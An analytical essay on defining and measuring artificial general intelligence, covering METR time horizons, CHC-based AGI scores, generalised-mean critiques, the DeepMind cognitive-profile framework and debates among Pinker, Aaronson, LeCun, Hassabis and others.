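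The 80 percent horizon is often more useful than the 50 percent horizon. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* points out that users need a higher chance of success when they can't easily check the work or when a failure would have serious consequences. A Huxiu essay gives GPT-6 Astra a horizon of 12 hours at 50 percent and 70 minutes at 80 percent, but these figures don't come from METR. Twelve hours was also the reported horizon of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, so the essay may have mixed up the two models.

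### The gap between 12 hours and 70 minutes

If the figures are right, the gap between them is surprisingly large. The natural comparison is with an agent that has the same chance of failing in every hour of a task, however long the task is. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) takes its title from this idea, because the chance of success would then decay as a radioactive material does. The chance of completing a task of t hours would be

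S(t) = e^(−λt),

where λ (lambda) is the failure rate per hour. A success rate of 50 percent at 12 hours gives λ = ln 2 / 12, or about 0.058, so the agent has a 5.6 percent chance of failing in each hour. It would reach 80 percent at ln(1/0.8) / 0.058, or about 3.9 hours. The 80 percent horizon of such an agent is always about 32 percent of its 50 percent horizon.

The next table compares this prediction with the reported figures. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from *The Ineliminable Anchor*, and those for GPT-5 come from a forum user's posts in *tdko's shortform*.

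| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the failure rate is constant | Reported 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55 minutes | 18 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12 hours | 3 hours 52 minutes | 70 minutes |

A constant failure rate fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet well but not the later models. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-6 Astra, the 50 percent horizon became 13 times longer, but the 80 percent horizon became only three and a half times longer. An agent with a constant failure rate and a 12-hour 50 percent horizon would complete about 93 percent of 70-minute tasks. GPT-6 Astra completes only 80 percent of them, so it fails about three times as often as expected. If it had a constant failure rate and completed 80 percent of 70-minute tasks, it would complete only about 10 percent of 12-hour tasks, but it completes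 50 percent.

Mistakes that lead to more mistakes can't be the reason, because they would make the failure rate rise during a task. The 80 percent horizon would then be more than 32 percent of the 50 percent horizon, not less.

A better explanation is that the agent can do some tasks almost every time and others almost never, for reasons that have little to do with length. Suppose it always fails at 16 percent of tasks, however short they are, and has a constant failure rate λ on the rest. Its chance of success at tasks of length t is then 0.84 × e^(−λt). If this is 50 percent at 12 hours, it is 80 percent at about 68 minutes, which is very close to the reported figure. Other assumptions could produce the same two numbers, so this model is only an illustration.

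METR has some direct evidence for this kind of unevenness. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50 percent chance of success on each attempt, six attempts at a task would all have the same result only about 3 percent of the time.

This affects what "unreliable" means. If an agent fails at random, a user who can recognise a good result may only need to run it again. If the agent lacks an ability the task requires, running it again won't help, and the problem is better described as a lack of skill or transfer. The second kind of failure causes less trouble once users know which tasks to avoid, but they often can't tell in advance.

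Measurement error may still explain some of the gap. A task with a broken scoring program looks like a task the agent can't do, and even a few broken tasks can shorten the 80 percent horizon considerably. METR says it doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon partly because that figure would be too sensitive to broken tasks.

METR assumes that difficulty rises steadily each time the time a task takes humans doubles. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They found that tasks of 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks of two minutes, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Progress from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A small change in ability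 can also move a horizon between two and 30 minutes a long way, so GPT-5's 25-minute horizon is less precise than it appears.

Time horizons also can't show whether an agent is as reliable as a person, as Marcus's definition of AGI requires. METR's estimates of human time normally leave out the professionals' failed attempts. People also sometimes fail at unfamiliar 12-hour projects, so judging whether a 50 percent success rate is poor would require knowing the human success rate on the same tasks.

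## Scoring the whole range of abilities, 2025 to 2026

METR's time horizons come mostly from software tasks, so they don't measure whether a model can remember last week's conversation, hear a wrong note or find its way through a maze. In October 2025, a group of 33 researchers proposed a score that covers all of these abilities. Their paper, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". Versatility means breadth, and proficiency means depth in the sense of skill. The group includes Marcus, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory of human abilities that the score is based on.

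That theory is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. For over a century, psychologists have given people many different mental tests and used factor analysis, a statistical method, to find which results rise and fall together. For example, people who know a lot of words tend to know a lot of facts, so both probably reflect one broader ability. The theory has dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, a few broad ones such as reasoning and memory above them, and a single general factor at the top, because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the others. Nearly all major intelligence tests now follow it. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* points out, AI researchers had argued about general intelligence largely without using this work, although psychologists already had a definition.

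### Ten domains and two models

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the theory's broad abilities into ten domains, each worth 10 points. A system that scores 100 is an AGI.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Get the top grade in American advanced school exams | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a long document | 6 | 10 |
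| Mathematics | Solve problems from school competitions | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Find the rule behind a series of patterns | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film after watching it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a short story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible in a minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Trace a path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
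| Auditory processing | Decide whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Work out 9 × 10 × 11 quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's total is 30 points higher than GPT-4's. A third of the increase came from sight and hearing, which the tested version of GPT-4 lacked. Most of the rest came from reasoning, mathematics, and reading and writing.

Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage. In these tests, a tester shows the model something, then asks about it in a new session after the equivalent of two days or a week of other activity. The material might be a phone number, a 3,000-word story, or a named cipher that the model must later use to encrypt a message. In another test, the user says once that all formal emails should end with "Best" and a name, and the model must do this a week later without a reminder.

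The overall reasoning score also obscures GPT-5's zero on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. In this test, a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number without being told which, and learns only whether each choice was right. The rule then changes without warning, and most people soon notice and look for a new one. A model must make fewer than 15 errors to earn the test's single point.

Many of the points are all or nothing. A model earns the four points for avoiding hallucinations only if, without searching the web, it invents answers to fewer than 5 percent of the questions in a factual benchmark. A model that invents 6 percent gets the same zero as one that invents 60 percent, so a zero doesn't always mean that the ability is missing.

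Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than relying on a fixed set of questions, so testers can use new benchmarks as they appear and rephrase questions to catch a model that has memorised the answers. But two testers may give the same model different scores.

In August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and there seem to be no published scores for the leading models of 2026. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had results in areas including mathematics, computer use and professional work, but that nobody had directly tested it on some other abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence.

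In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100 was unlikely within a year. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) argue that ordinary research and engineering will supply most of what is missing. Adam Khoja, one of the 33 researchers, gave a 50 percent chance that a model would score at least 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. He later said newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

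### Workarounds for missing abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues say people can use GPT-5 on long projects, even if it can't store new memories, because developers use a model's strengths to make up for its weaknesses. They call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they make systems look more general than they are.

One workaround is to give the model a very long input, which it handles in working memory. For example, a programmer can paste in a whole program and a record of everything that has happened so far. This takes a lot of computation, and the model can miss what matters in so much text. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this workaround to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. They suggest giving the model a real long-term memory, such as a small additional network whose connection strengths keep changing during use.

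Another workaround is to let the model search for facts. This helps because the model can't reliably recall what it learned in training, but it can also hide that the model has no lasting record of its dealings with a user. A search engine can find the date of a battle, but not what the user decided last Tuesday unless someone has stored it.

Hendrycks and colleagues therefore switch off search and other outside tools for their memory tests, though they allow search for questions about current affairs. Burnell and colleagues, whose Google DeepMind framework appeared five months later, prefer to test a system with its built-in tools. They point out that the human brain also consists of connected parts with different functions, and that developers often don't disclose how the parts of an AI system fit together. But they concede that if a system can look up historical events, a history test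 measures only how well it searches. They would at least give the same tools to the people the system is compared with.

The idea of contortions is useful because it suggests where a system that does well on short tasks will fail. But a workaround isn't necessarily a sign of shallow ability. Doctors look up doses, and people write shopping lists. A workaround should be judged by whether it works as well as the ability it replaces, and some of the memory tests could show this if testers let the model keep notes. A notes file would make it easy to repeat a phone number after two days. It would help less with the email test, because the model would still have to connect an old note to the email it was writing without a reminder.

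### Strengths that pay for gaps

Because the domain scores are added together, a system could score 90 with no long-term memory storage at all, although it would be badly impaired. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total.

Henry Molaison's case supports their concern. After brain surgery in 1953, he could no longer form lasting memories of new events. He still scored above average on a standard intelligence test, but he needed care for the rest of his life.

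Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets strengths pay for gaps, and proposes a family of stricter averages, known as generalised means:

AGIₚ = [ (s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n ]^(1/p)

- s₁ to sₙ are the system's scores in the n domains, each from 0 to 100.
- p controls how far a high score in one domain can make up for a low score in another. The lower p is, the less it can.

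When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary (arithmetic) mean. When p is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which is n divided by the sum of 1/s across the domains. The formula is undefined when p is 0, so Fourati uses the value it approaches there, the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of all n scores. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

Suppose a system scores 90 in nine domains and 10 in the tenth. Its developers can afford to improve one domain by ten points.

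| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine domains at 90, one at 10 | 82 | 72 | 50 |
| The weak domain improves to 20 | 83 | 77 | 67 |
| A strong domain improves to 100 instead | 83 | 73 | 50 |

Developers have no reason to work on the weak domain if the overall score is an arithmetic mean, and almost no reason to work on anything else if it is a harmonic mean.

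Fourati doesn't choose a single value of p. The final score is the average height of the curve as p goes from −1 to 1:

AGI_AUC = ½ ∫ AGIₚ dp, from p = −1 to p = 1.

Fourati then recalculated the results for GPT-4 and GPT-5, with a total for GPT-5 that is one point higher than the 57 above.

| | Arithmetic (p = 1) | p = 0.5 | Geometric (p = 0) | Harmonic (p = −1) | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
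| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

On this measure, GPT-5 is less than a quarter of the way to AGI instead of more than halfway. But the exact figure means little, because it depends on how zeros are replaced. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so GPT-5's zero for memory storage should make its mean zero too. Fourati avoids this by replacing every zero with a millionth of the full score. If the replacement were one percent, the geometric mean would be about 39 instead of 16, and the final score would be about 36 instead of 24, even though no memory test could distinguish the two replacements.

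The final score is also very sensitive to the weakest domain. Fourati imagines a future model that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30 percent instead of zero for memory storage. The arithmetic mean would rise by three points, from 58 to 61, but the final score would more than double, to about 55. That jump may be right if memory is holding the system back, but most of it is an artefact if the zero is partly due to the way the tests award points.

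Fourati supports the stricter score by noting that 24 is close to GPT-5's results on one hard reasoning benchmark, which range from 10 to 18 percent depending on the version. This is weak evidence, because one can find a benchmark to match almost any number. Fourati's comparison of 17 benchmarks includes two mathematics tests on which GPT-5.1 scored 94 percent and 1 percent.

The best of the four models in that comparison, Gemini 3 Pro, averages about 72 percent on the 17 benchmarks and has a final score of 67. Its lowest result, 23.4 percent, is on a set of very hard math contest problems. Most people would score close to zero on those without being any less generally intelligent. The formula treats a low score on a hard test like a missing ability, so its results depend on choosing tests of abilities that a general intelligence must have.

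Even some of the ten human domains may fail this condition. A blind professor who scored zero in vision and 90 in the other nine domains would have an arithmetic mean of 81, but a geometric mean of about 23 with Fourati's replacement for zero. Nobody would conclude that the professor lacked general intelligence. Losing the ability to form memories is much more disabling than losing sight, and a formula that treats all ten domains alike can't reflect this difference.

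### Comparison with a sample of people

Most of Hendrycks and colleagues' tests use a pass mark. Burnell and colleagues instead want to place each system within the range of human performance, much as their Google DeepMind colleagues did in the earlier Levels of AGI. Their framework of March 2026 has eight basic faculties:

- **Perception:** taking in and interpreting information from the senses, or directly from text.
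- **Generation:** producing speech, text, movements and actions on a computer.
- **Attention:** concentrating on what matters and ignoring distractions.
- **Learning:** acquiring new knowledge and skills.
- **Memory:** keeping information over time and finding it again.
- **Reasoning:** drawing valid conclusions.
- **Metacognition:** knowing one's own abilities and monitoring one's own thinking.
- **Executive functions:** planning, resisting impulses and switching between ways of thinking.

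Two further faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of the ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, though they still want to measure it. Hendrycks and colleagues treat speed as a full domain but have none for metacognition, although a system that can detect when it is likely to be wrong is much easier to rely on.

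The method has three steps. First, testers give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should stay private and vary in format and difficulty, and an independent organisation should check the tasks and the results. Second, a large sample of adults does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent the population, except that everyone in it has finished secondary school. Third, testers work out what percentage of the sample the system beats in each faculty. The ten percentages make up the system's cognitive profile.

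Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles. A system below the human median in at least one of ten faculties would probably struggle with some practical tasks. A system above the median in all ten would probably do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, though the researchers would want to examine it further before drawing conclusions.

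They say that the middle profile would match the abilities of at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but it isn't the same half each time, so the standard, like Morris and colleagues' levels, is more demanding than it first appears. Suppose a system is just above the median in everything. If the ten faculties were unrelated in people, it would beat only one person in 1,024 at all ten, and everyone else would be better than it at something. Human abilities are related, so the true share would be larger, but probably still well below half. For the same reason, most people in the sample would fall below the median in at least one faculty.

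The framework so far contains only imaginary profiles, because many of the tests don't exist. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many good benchmarks in other areas are public, so developers may have trained models on the answers. When Google announced the framework, it launched a competition to design better tests. The competition offers $200,000 in prize money for tests of five faculties, according to *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026), a Chinese article on what the arrival of AGI would mean.

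### Human abilities as a standard for machines

The main advantage of both frameworks is that they show the gaps in a system's abilities. Using a list of domains that psychologists drew up for other purposes also makes it harder to choose tests that favour a particular system. Aguilera Briones credits the CHC definition with this, because a model can't pass by excelling in only a few domains. But the definition's independence is limited, because Hendrycks and colleagues, rather than psychologists, decided how to adapt the tests to machines and how many points to award, and they already knew what language models could do.

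*A Definition of AGI* gives the domains equal weight because its authors didn't know which mattered most for AI. Doubling the weight of long-term memory storage would lower GPT-5's score from 57 to 52, and leaving out vision, hearing and speed would raise it to 63. No choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead, since GPT-5 did at least as well in every domain. The weights within domains are harder to defend. Planning is worth one point out of 100, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly, and recognising speech is worth four.

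The standard of a "well-educated adult" is also higher than it sounds. To get full marks for finding the rules behind patterns, a system must reach the 90th percentile of people. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100 represents someone who has mastered all the tested areas, not just anyone with a degree. Many graduates would therefore score below 100, perhaps far below, but the group didn't test a sample of people to find out.

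A deeper objection is that human test theory may not apply to machines at all. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) asks whether using CHC theory to assess language models is a category error, and hypothesises that their scores on such tests have little to do with their actual performance. The theory summarises patterns in how abilities vary among people, and short tests rely on those patterns. Someone who can repeat a phone number after two days can probably remember many other things, but a tape recorder can repeat the number perfectly and do nothing else. Mancoridis and colleagues raised a similar objection to judging models by exams written for people.

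Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They give reasoning no extra weight because reasoning tests, though good predictors of how people do on other mental tests, may not be for AI. But the charge of a category error seems too strong. Remembering a story for two days is useful to a person or a machine, however either does it, and a test can measure it directly. Inferring a whole broad ability from a few such tasks is riskier, though testers can reduce the risk by using more tasks and more varied ones.

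The frameworks measure breadth and skill better than they measure transfer. Aguilera Briones points out that breadth in the CHC definition means covering all the domains, and doesn't require a system to cope with conditions unlike those it was trained on. Only the reasoning domain and the memory storage tests come close to what Goertzel and the other founders meant by "general", and a model could lose all 20 points for these and still score 80.

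A list of faculties may also fail to show whether a system can use them together. Suppose an office assistant learns on Monday that a client hates phone calls, and on Friday has to rearrange a meeting with them. The assistant needs to remember the remark, realise that it matters now, and change the plan. A system might pass separate tests of memory, social cognition and planning and still phone the client. Burnell and colleagues include two combined faculties for this reason, and Hendrycks and colleagues use some tasks that draw on several abilities, such as following a film. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not yet established how strengths and weaknesses in each faculty affect practical work, and they would still test any system on the actual job before using it.

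## The dispute over whether general intelligence exists, 2022 to 2026

These definitions of AGI all assume that general intelligence exists, which some prominent researchers deny. If those researchers are right, people don't have general intelligence, and there is no point in asking whether language models do.

### Pinker's objection

In June 2022, while Alexander and Marcus were arguing about scaling, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the concept of general intelligence is "meaningless". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson published Pinker's essay with his own reply in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022).

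Pinker thinks most descriptions of AGI are either circular or mystical. "Smarter than humans in every way" is circular because it doesn't explain what "smarter" means. A power to solve any problem is mystical because no physical system could have one. He would define intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". Whether a basketball strategy is intelligent, for example, can depend on whether the team wants to win or lose and whether it plays under professional or college rules. Pinker infers that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and expects only "better and better gadgets".

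Pinker's definition is almost the same as Legg and Hutter's, but they drew the opposite conclusion. Because one agent can do well in many environments, they averaged its performance across them. Pinker wrote that no logician had worked out what general intelligence would ideally consist of. Legg and Hutter had published their attempt fifteen years earlier, although its weights turned out to be arbitrary. The basketball example is also weak evidence for many separate intelligences. A player who understands the game well enough to win is also best able to lose on purpose without getting caught, and would soon learn the college rules.

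Aaronson admitted that he had no definition of general intelligence either, but he offered the example of an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say and thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours. If thinking is a kind of computation, simulating Einstein's neurons would be enough to create such an AI. He then added John von Neumann, Jane Austen and thousands of interacting copies to the example, and asked whether anyone would refuse to call these AIs superintelligent.

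Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". In the early 1950s, for example, Einstein thought that only a world government could stop mankind from destroying itself. Pinker also doubted that speed would help much, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. In a blind search through theories written as strings of bits, searching a thousand times faster extends the search only to theories about ten bits longer, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. But Einstein didn't search blindly, and Aaronson answered that the imagined AI would have his talent for finding shortcuts. Pinker's stronger objection is that experiments would take as long as they do now, so science as a whole would not go a thousand times faster.

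A month later Aaronson, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, passed on a question from the blogger Sarah Constantin. She asked why, if Pinker accepts that people differ in g, the general factor in human intelligence tests, a machine couldn't have far more of it. Pinker answered that g is like an overall pentathlon score. Better swimmers tend to be better shooters too, but the score doesn't explain how bodies work. He compared superintelligence with Superman's flight, X-ray vision and superhuman strength, which anyone would recognise but no single physiology would supply.

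Aaronson preferred a comparison with computers. A 19th-century sceptic could have asked why anyone would want one device to play music, keep a calendar, send messages and do difficult sums. All of these turned out to be information processing, which one kind of machine can do. Whether intelligence is more like computing or Superman's powers is an empirical question, and language models are evidence for Aaronson's side. Pinker wrote in 2022 that no one was using GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs, except to show how well it could fake them. People now use language models for both, and developers did not have to build a separate system for each.

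### Specialised humans and the no-free-lunch theorem

Yann LeCun, then about to leave his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, made a different objection on a podcast in December 2025. He said that people use "general intelligence" to mean human intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised. He says of humans at chess that "We suck", because we lack the memory to follow many branching lines of play (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence “complete BS”*). He thinks we don't notice our limits because "we're general in all of the problems that we can imagine" (Fast Company, 2025), and there are many that we can't imagine.

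LeCun has also supported this view with a counting argument. Three dots, each black or white, can form 2³ = 8 pictures. A rule that sorts these pictures into two groups can put each picture in either group, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. With a million dots, roughly one for each fibre in the optic nerve, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules. The human visual system could learn only a tiny fraction of them.

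The no-free-lunch theorem extends this point to every learner. No learning method beats any other on average over all possible problems. For example, suppose two switches control a lamp, and a learner sees what the lamp does in three of the four switch positions. The lamp can be on or off in each position, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. Exactly two of them fit what the learner has seen, and they disagree about the fourth position. If all 16 rules are equally likely, every method of predicting the fourth position is right half the time, even one that always bets against the obvious pattern.

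But the problems people meet are not a random sample of all possible problems. Someone who knows how electricians wire the two switches on a staircase can almost always predict whether the lamp will be on. According to *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), the theorem matters in practice only to the extent that a learner's assumptions fail to match real-world problems. Almost all the rules in LeCun's count have no pattern, so stating one means listing the answer for every picture. Nobody would want to learn such a rule, and being unable to learn it is a poor reason to call people specialised.

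A stronger version of the theorem doesn't rely on averages. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) deals with programs that learn to predict sequences of zeros and ones. For any such program, one can construct a sequence in which every digit is the opposite of what the program predicts. Another program can get every digit right by following the same construction, so every learner fails at something that another could learn. For every learner there is also one that can learn everything the first can "and more besides", which means that one learner can be more general than another even though none is the most general.

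### General and universal intelligence

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, which covers every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise somewhat. He used "general" to mean that a system with the right architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He based this on the Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation. He regards brains and AI models as approximate Turing machines. As for chess, he found it amazing that people with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could have invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

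LeCun answered in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a paper written with Judah Goldfeder and two others. They deny confusing the two ideas and say that people have neither kind of intelligence. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they don't find obvious, people have so little memory, time and attention that they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They add that even Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, because it is fairly easy to write a program that plays much better.

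Goldfeder and his co-authors are right that the Turing machine does little to support Hassabis's argument. With enough time and memory, a home computer from the 1980s could also carry out any computation, but nobody would call it generally intelligent, because being able to run any program is different from being able to find the right one. His remark about inventing chess is a better argument, because it concerns what people have done with limited memory and time. Evolution did not prepare anyone for chess, so even a mediocre player shows that people can learn things far removed from what they evolved to do. Goldfeder and his co-authors also mention that some animals echolocate much better than people. But some blind people have taught themselves to detect obstacles by clicking their tongues and listening for the echo, which shows that people can learn echolocation, even if they are far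 less skilled at it than bats.

Hassabis and LeCun disagree more about what "general intelligence" means than about existing machines. Fortune (2026) reported from the World Economic Forum in January that Hassabis considered current systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI. His colleague Legg was more optimistic. According to The Decoder, he had said a month earlier that "minimal AGI", able to do many human cognitive tasks, could arrive as early as 2028.

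### Adaptable specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" (SAI) instead of AGI. An SAI could learn to outdo people at any task they can do, and learn useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. They expect such systems to specialise, so the AI that predicts protein structures would not also do laundry. When a system has limited resources, each added task leaves less for the others, and training on one task can make it worse at another.

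However, training on many tasks can also help when the tasks have something in common, as they acknowledge. Language models are the obvious example.

Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that language models are a good route to SAI, partly because errors accumulate. If a model has a probability e of getting each word wrong, the chance that all n words are right is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a text of 1,000 words is right only 37 percent of the time. But this assumes that the model never corrects its mistakes, and reasoning models often do correct them. Goldfeder and colleagues prefer systems with a world model, which predict in outline how a situation will develop and use the prediction to plan.

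SAI also has some of the faults that Goldfeder and colleagues find in AGI. They say that Hassabis's definition, a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", isn't truly general because it is limited to human abilities and leaves out physical tasks. But SAI, as a machine that could learn to beat people at anything, including physical work, would be more general than most definitions of AGI require. It would come close to what Goertzel and the other founders had in mind. Goldfeder and colleagues say that their definition is most similar to Chollet's, but they object to calling such a system "general". This is a strange standard, because the word doesn't ordinarily mean unlimited. A general practitioner, for example, doesn't perform heart surgery.

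SAI may also be no easier to measure. Suppose one system learns a card game in an hour and welding in a month, while another takes a day to learn the game and a week to learn welding. Which system adapts faster depends on how much each task counts. Legg and Hutter had the same problem with their weights. Goldfeder and colleagues leave open how to decide which tasks are useful enough to include.

### Generality relative to a set of tasks

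Angshul Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that nobody can say whether a system is general without first saying what it is general at. He writes the claim that an agent A is an AGI as

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B).

- T is the set of possible tasks.
- μ (mu) is the distribution of tasks, or how often each one comes up.
- Π (pi) is the measure of success.
- B is the budget of computation, memory, time, practice and outside tools.

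An AGI has to meet nine conditions, which include learning during a task, benefiting from earlier tasks and knowing how likely it is to succeed. The simplest is breadth:

P( Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ ) ≥ 1 − δ, for a task τ drawn at random according to μ.

In words, the agent must reach the standard θ on all but a fraction δ of the tasks.

To prove that whether an agent passes depends on the distribution of tasks, Majumdar takes one task that the agent does well and another that it does badly. The agent passes if only the first comes up and fails if only the second does. The proof is valid, but the same reasoning would show that no car is reliable, because any car would fail if it were driven only underwater.

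Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can stop an agent from being an AGI, but he proves something weaker. Suppose the standard allows failure on 5 percent of tasks. Replacing 6 percent of the tasks with one that the agent can't do will certainly make it fail the standard. Replacing one percent will do so only if the agent was already failing on more than about 4 percent. His related theorem about robustness is wrong as stated. He concludes that an agent isn't robust to a change, such as rewording, if the change seriously harms its performance on any share of the tasks, however small. But an agent harmed by rewording on only one percent of tasks can still meet a standard that allows failure on 5 percent.

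He also shows that no finite test can settle whether an agent is an AGI for every possible distribution, since the test may not include the tasks the agent fails. If the agent fails 6 percent of tasks, a random test of ten tasks has a 54 percent chance of including none of them. With a hundred tasks, the chance is 0.2 percent, so in practice this is mostly a reason to use longer tests.

Majumdar's most ambitious claim is that no program can reliably determine from an agent's code whether the agent is an AGI, so an AI could not certify itself or an improved successor. He relies on Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can correctly answer, for every other program, even a simple question about what it computes, such as whether it ever outputs zero. But Rice's theorem concerns programs that may run forever, and Majumdar's agents have a fixed budget. If the list of tasks is finite, someone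 could in principle run the agent on all of them. Even where the theorem does apply, it doesn't rule out good tests of particular agents, just as it doesn't prevent programmers from finding bugs in particular programs.

These results barely undermine the ordinary use of the word. People call a car reliable without listing roads and weather, because their listeners can guess roughly which conditions they mean. Majumdar's demand for precision matters more when a lot depends on the answer, as it did in OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft. He also calls predictions of when AGI will arrive category errors, but forecasters can avoid the problem by naming the tasks, as Marcus did when he offered Musk a bet.

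### AGI as a research goal

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and fifteen colleagues argued in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, presented at a leading machine learning conference in 2025, that AGI might be a bad goal even if the term has a definite meaning. They think the shared word makes researchers believe they agree when they don't, and makes poor science easier because researchers can interpret almost any good result as progress toward a vague goal. They also think aiming for AGI makes choices about values look purely technical and gives a few rich companies most of the say over what the field does. As a warning, they cite the decades when most researchers neglected neural networks while industry invested heavily in expert systems.

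They object to generality itself because it lets developers put off deciding what a system is for, much as programmers put off tidying their code. They call this "generality debt". It makes testing harder, because nobody can test a system advertised for everything the way engineers test a bridge for the traffic it will carry. They also list eight things that machine learning researchers have meant by generality, from the variety of tasks a system can do to performance that surprises people.

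Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers pursue many specific goals and give other disciplines and the affected communities more influence over choosing them. LeCun also complains that the field has become too uniform, but he wants a smaller change, replacing one shared goal with another.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discuss the reply that researchers should define AGI better, as Morris and colleagues tried to do with their levels. They can't rule out that this would help, but they think AGI appeals to people largely because it promises to unify the field, a promise that conflicts with having many goals. They also think the word attracts hype however carefully researchers define it. If the field must have a single goal, they suggest benefiting human beings, which is at least as vague as AGI.

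Much of their evidence is about AI research in general, and researchers would probably chase top benchmark scores even if nobody mentioned AGI. The complaint about testing is harder to answer, and Burnell and colleagues partly accept it, since they also want tests on the actual job.

### A vague destination

Critics also point to the growing disagreement about AGI as a sign that the term never meant much. In 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving answered by comparing AGI to London. Drivers in Scotland agree that London is to the south, but drivers in its outer suburbs may disagree about whether they have arrived. One would therefore expect more disagreement if the concept was vague but meaningful and machines were getting close.

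The history of the term fits Irving's comparison. Hardly anyone thought MYCIN or Deep Blue was generally intelligent, whereas recent language models meet some definitions and fail others. But we would expect the same pattern if "AGI" had several distinct meanings and the older systems satisfied none of them. Those meanings would be like separate destinations in roughly the same direction. Irving's comparison is a good answer to the charge that the term is empty, but people who use it may still mean different things.

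### Breadth and depth as matters of degree

If generality comes in degrees, "broad but shallow" describes how fast a system's breadth shrinks as the standard rises or the tasks become less familiar. It is not a separate category between narrow and general. The figures below show the share of tasks that each of two imaginary systems can do.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks, some serious errors allowed | 95% | 60% |
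| Familiar tasks, very few errors allowed | 60% | 50% |
| Unfamiliar tasks, very few errors allowed | 20% | 45% |

System A's fall from 95 to 60 percent reflects a lack of reliability, and its further fall to 20 percent reflects a lack of transfer. A company that wants help with routine office work and can check the results should choose A, while an expedition to another planet should choose B. Both can make these choices without deciding which system is really general.

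Marcus may be right that language models resemble system A. If so, they are less general than people in some respects, but they could still have some general intelligence. To conclude that they aren't AGI, he also needs a threshold, and he sets it at the human level. Goertzel calls that level arbitrary, but it matters in practice, because a machine that reaches it can do work that now requires a person.

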